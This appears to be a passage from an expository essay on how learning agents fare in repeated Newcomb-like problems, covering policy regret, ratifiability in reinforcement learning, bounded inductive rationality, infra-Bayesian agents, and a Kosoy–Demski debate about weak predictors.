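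Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its external regret by provoking the opponent into making every act equally bad. They write that such a learner is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." The two-boxer does something similar, since its habit of two-boxing keeps box B empty and makes one-boxing look worthless.

The formula for external regret changes the learner's current act but not its earlier ones. A perfect predictor would also foresee that change, so the table has to treat the boxes' contents as moves already made. This difficulty disappears if the predictor fills box B whenever the learner took only box B in the previous round. After the first round, a learner that always makes the same choice gets the same payoffs from this predictor as from a perfect one.

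### Mistakes that a learner can't undo

No learner can guarantee that its policy regret will grow more slowly than T against every opponent. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses an opponent who remembers the learner's first act forever. Let p be the learner's chance of trying some act y first, where p is above zero. If the learner starts with y, it loses one unit in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it never loses anything. Always choosing some other act would have avoided all losses, so the learner's expected policy regret grows in proportion to p × T. Its external regret is zero, because in each later round every act leads to the same loss.

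No learning method can avoid large regret in some repeated versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose one predictor fills box B in all later rounds only if the learner starts by taking box B alone, and another does so only if the learner starts by taking both boxes. The learner doesn't know which predictor it faces, and it can't find out before its first act settles the contents of box B for every later round. Whatever probability it gives to starting with one box, at least one of the predictors will cost it an average of about $499,500 per round in the long run.

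A learner can do much better if the opponent remembers only recent acts. Arora and colleagues proved a regret bound for opponents who respond only to the current act and the last m acts. Their method takes an algorithm with low external regret and makes it repeat each choice for a batch of rounds before it sees the average result. Only the first m rounds of a batch are affected by choices from earlier batches.

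Against a predictor who goes by the previous round, a learner can keep the same choice for a batch of 100 rounds. If it switches from both boxes to one, it finds one empty box and then 99 full ones, an average of $990,000 per round. If it switches from one box to both, it gets $1,001,000 once and then $1,000 each time, an average of $11,000. Comparing batch averages therefore shows the advantage of one-boxing, which can't be seen by comparing the options within a single round. With suitable batch lengths and a standard algorithm, policy regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so average regret per round shrinks to zero as T increases.

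A CDT agent that cared about later rounds would also take one box against this predictor, because its act in one round causes the forecast in the next. The theorem therefore doesn't favour LDT over CDT. Ryabko and Hutter, in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), gave a broader condition for learning. Roughly, an agent can eventually do as well as possible in any environment on a countable list if every environment on the list lets it recover quickly from mistakes.

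### Learners that drift towards two boxes

Many reinforcement learning programs keep a running estimate of each act's reward and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what these programs do when the reward depends on both the act and the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts. Their predictor knows those probabilities but not which act the program will choose.

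Suppose the program takes only box B with probability x, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability. At x = 99%, the rounds in which it takes only box B pay $990,000 on average, and the rounds in which it takes both pay $991,000. Because of the extra $1,000, the program learns to take both boxes more often. The predictor then fills box B less often, which lowers both averages, but the rounds in which the program takes both boxes still pay $1,000 more on average at every value of x.

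Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it sometimes chooses is best given that the program has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the program eventually almost always chooses the act with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. Three standard learning rules meet the second condition if the program tries every act infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable and payoffs change smoothly with the policy.

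A program that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer collects evidence that two-boxing pays more. It then earns more than a program that keeps exploring. The result also changes if the predictor can forecast the act itself with fixed accuracy. One-boxing then pays far more on average, as in the original problem, so an ordinary learning program learns to one-box.

The program's random experiments thus resemble the test Yudkowsky's CDT theorist wanted, in which a force the predictor couldn't foresee presses a button. A learner that relies on such experiments learns what CDT recommends. Bell and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A self-driving car chooses at random whether to drive carefully or aggressively each day, and finds that careful driving prevents accidents but takes slightly longer. But other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. If all such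 cars drove carefully and everyone knew it, people would cut in front of them more often.

Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a program that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimate can't do that. Bell and colleagues also built a three-action problem in which a program with more gradual choice probabilities almost surely never settles, although a ratifiable policy exists. However, such programs can succeed in a version of Death in Damascus where the reward is 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo and 10 for surviving in either city. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and in simulations the programs reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

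### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define a learner that doesn't estimate what other acts would have paid. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner must meet two requirements:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
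2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's estimate, the learner must test it by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One hypothesis is "take only box B and expect $1,000,000". Every test of it succeeds against a perfect predictor, so the learner can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the learner's estimate must be at least $1,000,000, and by the first requirement its average reward must eventually match that estimate. This can happen only if the learner takes only box B in nearly every round.

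By the general theorem, if some easily identified option guarantees at least a certain reward whenever the learner takes it, the learner's long-run average reward will be at least that high. Two-boxing pays only $1,000 whenever the learner tries it, so the calculation leaves out the extra $1,000 the learner would have gained by two-boxing when the box was full. Oesterheld and colleagues say that in simple problems with predictors, these learners generally make the same choices as EDT.

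They also explain why they don't require low external regret. In a simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the learner's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. A learner that always plays safe gets 0.5 per round and one that always takes the other option gets nothing, yet both have an external regret of 0.5 per round. The promise-testing learner takes the safe option in nearly every round.

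Randomising can lower a learner's regret, but sometimes it also lowers its reward. In a Newcomb variant from Oesterheld and colleagues, the first act yields 1/4 + p/2, where p is the learner's probability of choosing it, and the second act yields p/4 more. Choosing the first act for certain gives a reward of 3/4 and a regret of 1/4. Choosing the second for certain gives a reward of only 1/4 and no regret. A learner that minimised external regret would therefore get only a third of the available reward.

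The guarantee holds only in the limit, so we can't infer from it how long learning takes or what the agent does in a single encounter. It also leaves out any effect of the current choice on later problems. The theorem avoids the difficulty about irreversible mistakes because its standard is only what the learner's remaining options could guarantee, even if the learner ruined its prospects in the first round.

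The guarantee is also weak when two such learners play each other. They can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that they can also converge close to almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the game of Chicken from the discussion of commitment races, a driver can secure −1 by swerving, and the theory guarantees neither driver more than that.

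### Infra-Bayesian agents

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed another approach, infra-Bayesianism, since 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions and rank its policies by their worst case, like Wheeler's imprecise bettor, who paid not to hear whether a coin toss "matched" the World Cup result.

The infra-Bayesian agent updates differently. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent carries their value forward as a fixed amount instead of discarding it, so that its ranking after the observation agrees with its ranking before (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

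Applied to Wheeler's bet, the rule removes the reason to avoid the friend. Let g be the probability of a German win, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the agent hears that the results matched, and that it would have bought the €40 ticket if they hadn't. Buying now has a total value, in euros, of:

(50g − 20) + (30 − 50g) = 10

The first bracket comes from cases where the results match, and the second from cases where they don't. If the agent doesn't buy, only the second bracket remains, which is −15 in the worst case. The agent therefore still buys and loses nothing by listening. Like UDT, it keeps counting possibilities it knows are false.

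Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds for learners that evaluate acts by their worst case. A model in their framework lists, for each act, the probability distributions over outcomes that nature may choose from. Nature can choose differently in every round and react to everything that has happened. The regret is:

T × (the best payoff that any act guarantees under the model) − the learner's expected total payoff

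In the model of a Newcomb predictor who is never wrong about the act, box B is full if the learner takes only that box and empty if it takes both. One-boxing then guarantees $1,000,000. A learner with low regret against this model must learn to take one box, and the definition doesn't require deciding whether the act causes the box to be full.

The bounds show which collections of models an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of T below 1. In one standard setting, with repeated episodes and finitely many states and acts, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), ignoring slower-growing factors. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match it.

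The benchmark is lower for the predictors that caused problems earlier. If the predictor reads the learner's probabilities instead of its act, a model that describes only acts must allow for box B being empty even when the learner takes one box. Two-boxing then gives the best guarantee, $1,000, so a learner that always takes both boxes meets the bound. A predictor who permanently punishes a first mistake lowers the benchmark in the same way, because the model must allow for that punishment from the start.

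A learner can recover one-boxing if it chooses among whole policies, including their action probabilities. Aryal and colleagues show this in a small experiment with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. Their agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. But they give the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn, and an ordinary expected-value calculation over policies would give the same answer.

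Another experiment shows that the worst-case rule can increase regret. The more rewarding of two levers may occasionally bring a loss of 1,000. If 99% of worlds contain this trap and a Bayesian agent thinks that only 1% do, it suffers the loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian one. If only 1% of worlds contain the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that chooses greedily with the right prior.

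Counterfactual mugging remains hard for all learners. Kosoy has argued that an agent can't easily learn from experience that a payment on heads depends on what it would do on tails. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, a learner that tried out complete policies could still learn that paying is worth $4,950 a week. But if one toss settles every week's game, as in Demski's version, a learner that sees tails learns only that paying costs $100, so it stops paying.

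### Must a learner take one box against a weak predictor?

In 2019, in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy and Demski argued about how much to demand of a learner. They discussed a repeated version of "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor.

Kosoy's answer depended on how the predictor makes its forecasts. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and will settle on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's code, the agent will settle on two-boxing. Kosoy didn't count two-boxing here as a failure, because she doubted that the problem was fair. She had once joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming that it defects only because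 it knows the other player will. A sufficiently weak predictor is no different from this program, and nobody should cooperate with it.

Demski replied with the example of an impatient agent that rarely meets the predictor. It takes both boxes each time because the next meeting is too far off to matter, yet it would like to be an agent that predictably takes one. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's choice at the previous meeting, the agent must be extremely impatient to take both boxes. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 next time, so the agent must value a dollar at the next meeting at less than a thousandth of a dollar today. The same thing happens without such impatience if the agent knows that this meeting is the last.

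Kosoy thought such an agent was right to take both boxes, since it prefers the money now, though it would commit to one-boxing if the predictor could see the commitment. Demski saw this willingness to commit as the problem. The two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having it, and he wanted a mathematical definition of regret that would include this.

Demski then changed the case so that the agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round, and the predictor is likely to be right from the start. A one-boxer would now earn more even in the first round, so impatience can't justify taking both boxes. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the first forecast would be right. She said the agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and would then also learn that one-boxing pays. She added that an agent with much more computing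 power could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski agreed that it could, but saw no reason why it would want to.

Kosoy and Demski agreed that a learner should take one box against a perfect predictor, and that an impatient agent should take both if the predictor's first guess is fixed in advance. They still disagreed about which policies a learner should be compared with. Kosoy wanted to include only policies that the learner could have discovered from experience. That standard makes theorems possible, but it leaves out the single encounter that Newcomb's problem originally described. Demski also wanted to include policies that the agent could have found by reasoning, but nobody in the exchange had a bound for those.

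Demski suggested that an agent could spend part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. It might then notice that deciding early gives better results when it faces a slow predictor, and it could commit to a choice before working out the predictor's forecast.

Kosoy described a predictor who sees the agent's internal state at the start of each round and tries to simulate the agent. The predictor succeeds if the agent runs no program that takes too much computation for her to simulate, and otherwise she may assume the worst. The agent can learn the partial hypothesis that she will cooperate if it cooperates and runs no such programs. If it can't exploit her, it can't expect more under any other hypothesis, so it settles on cooperation. An agent that has learned to limit its calculations in this way would give up some reward to avoid a calculation that told it more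 about the predictor.
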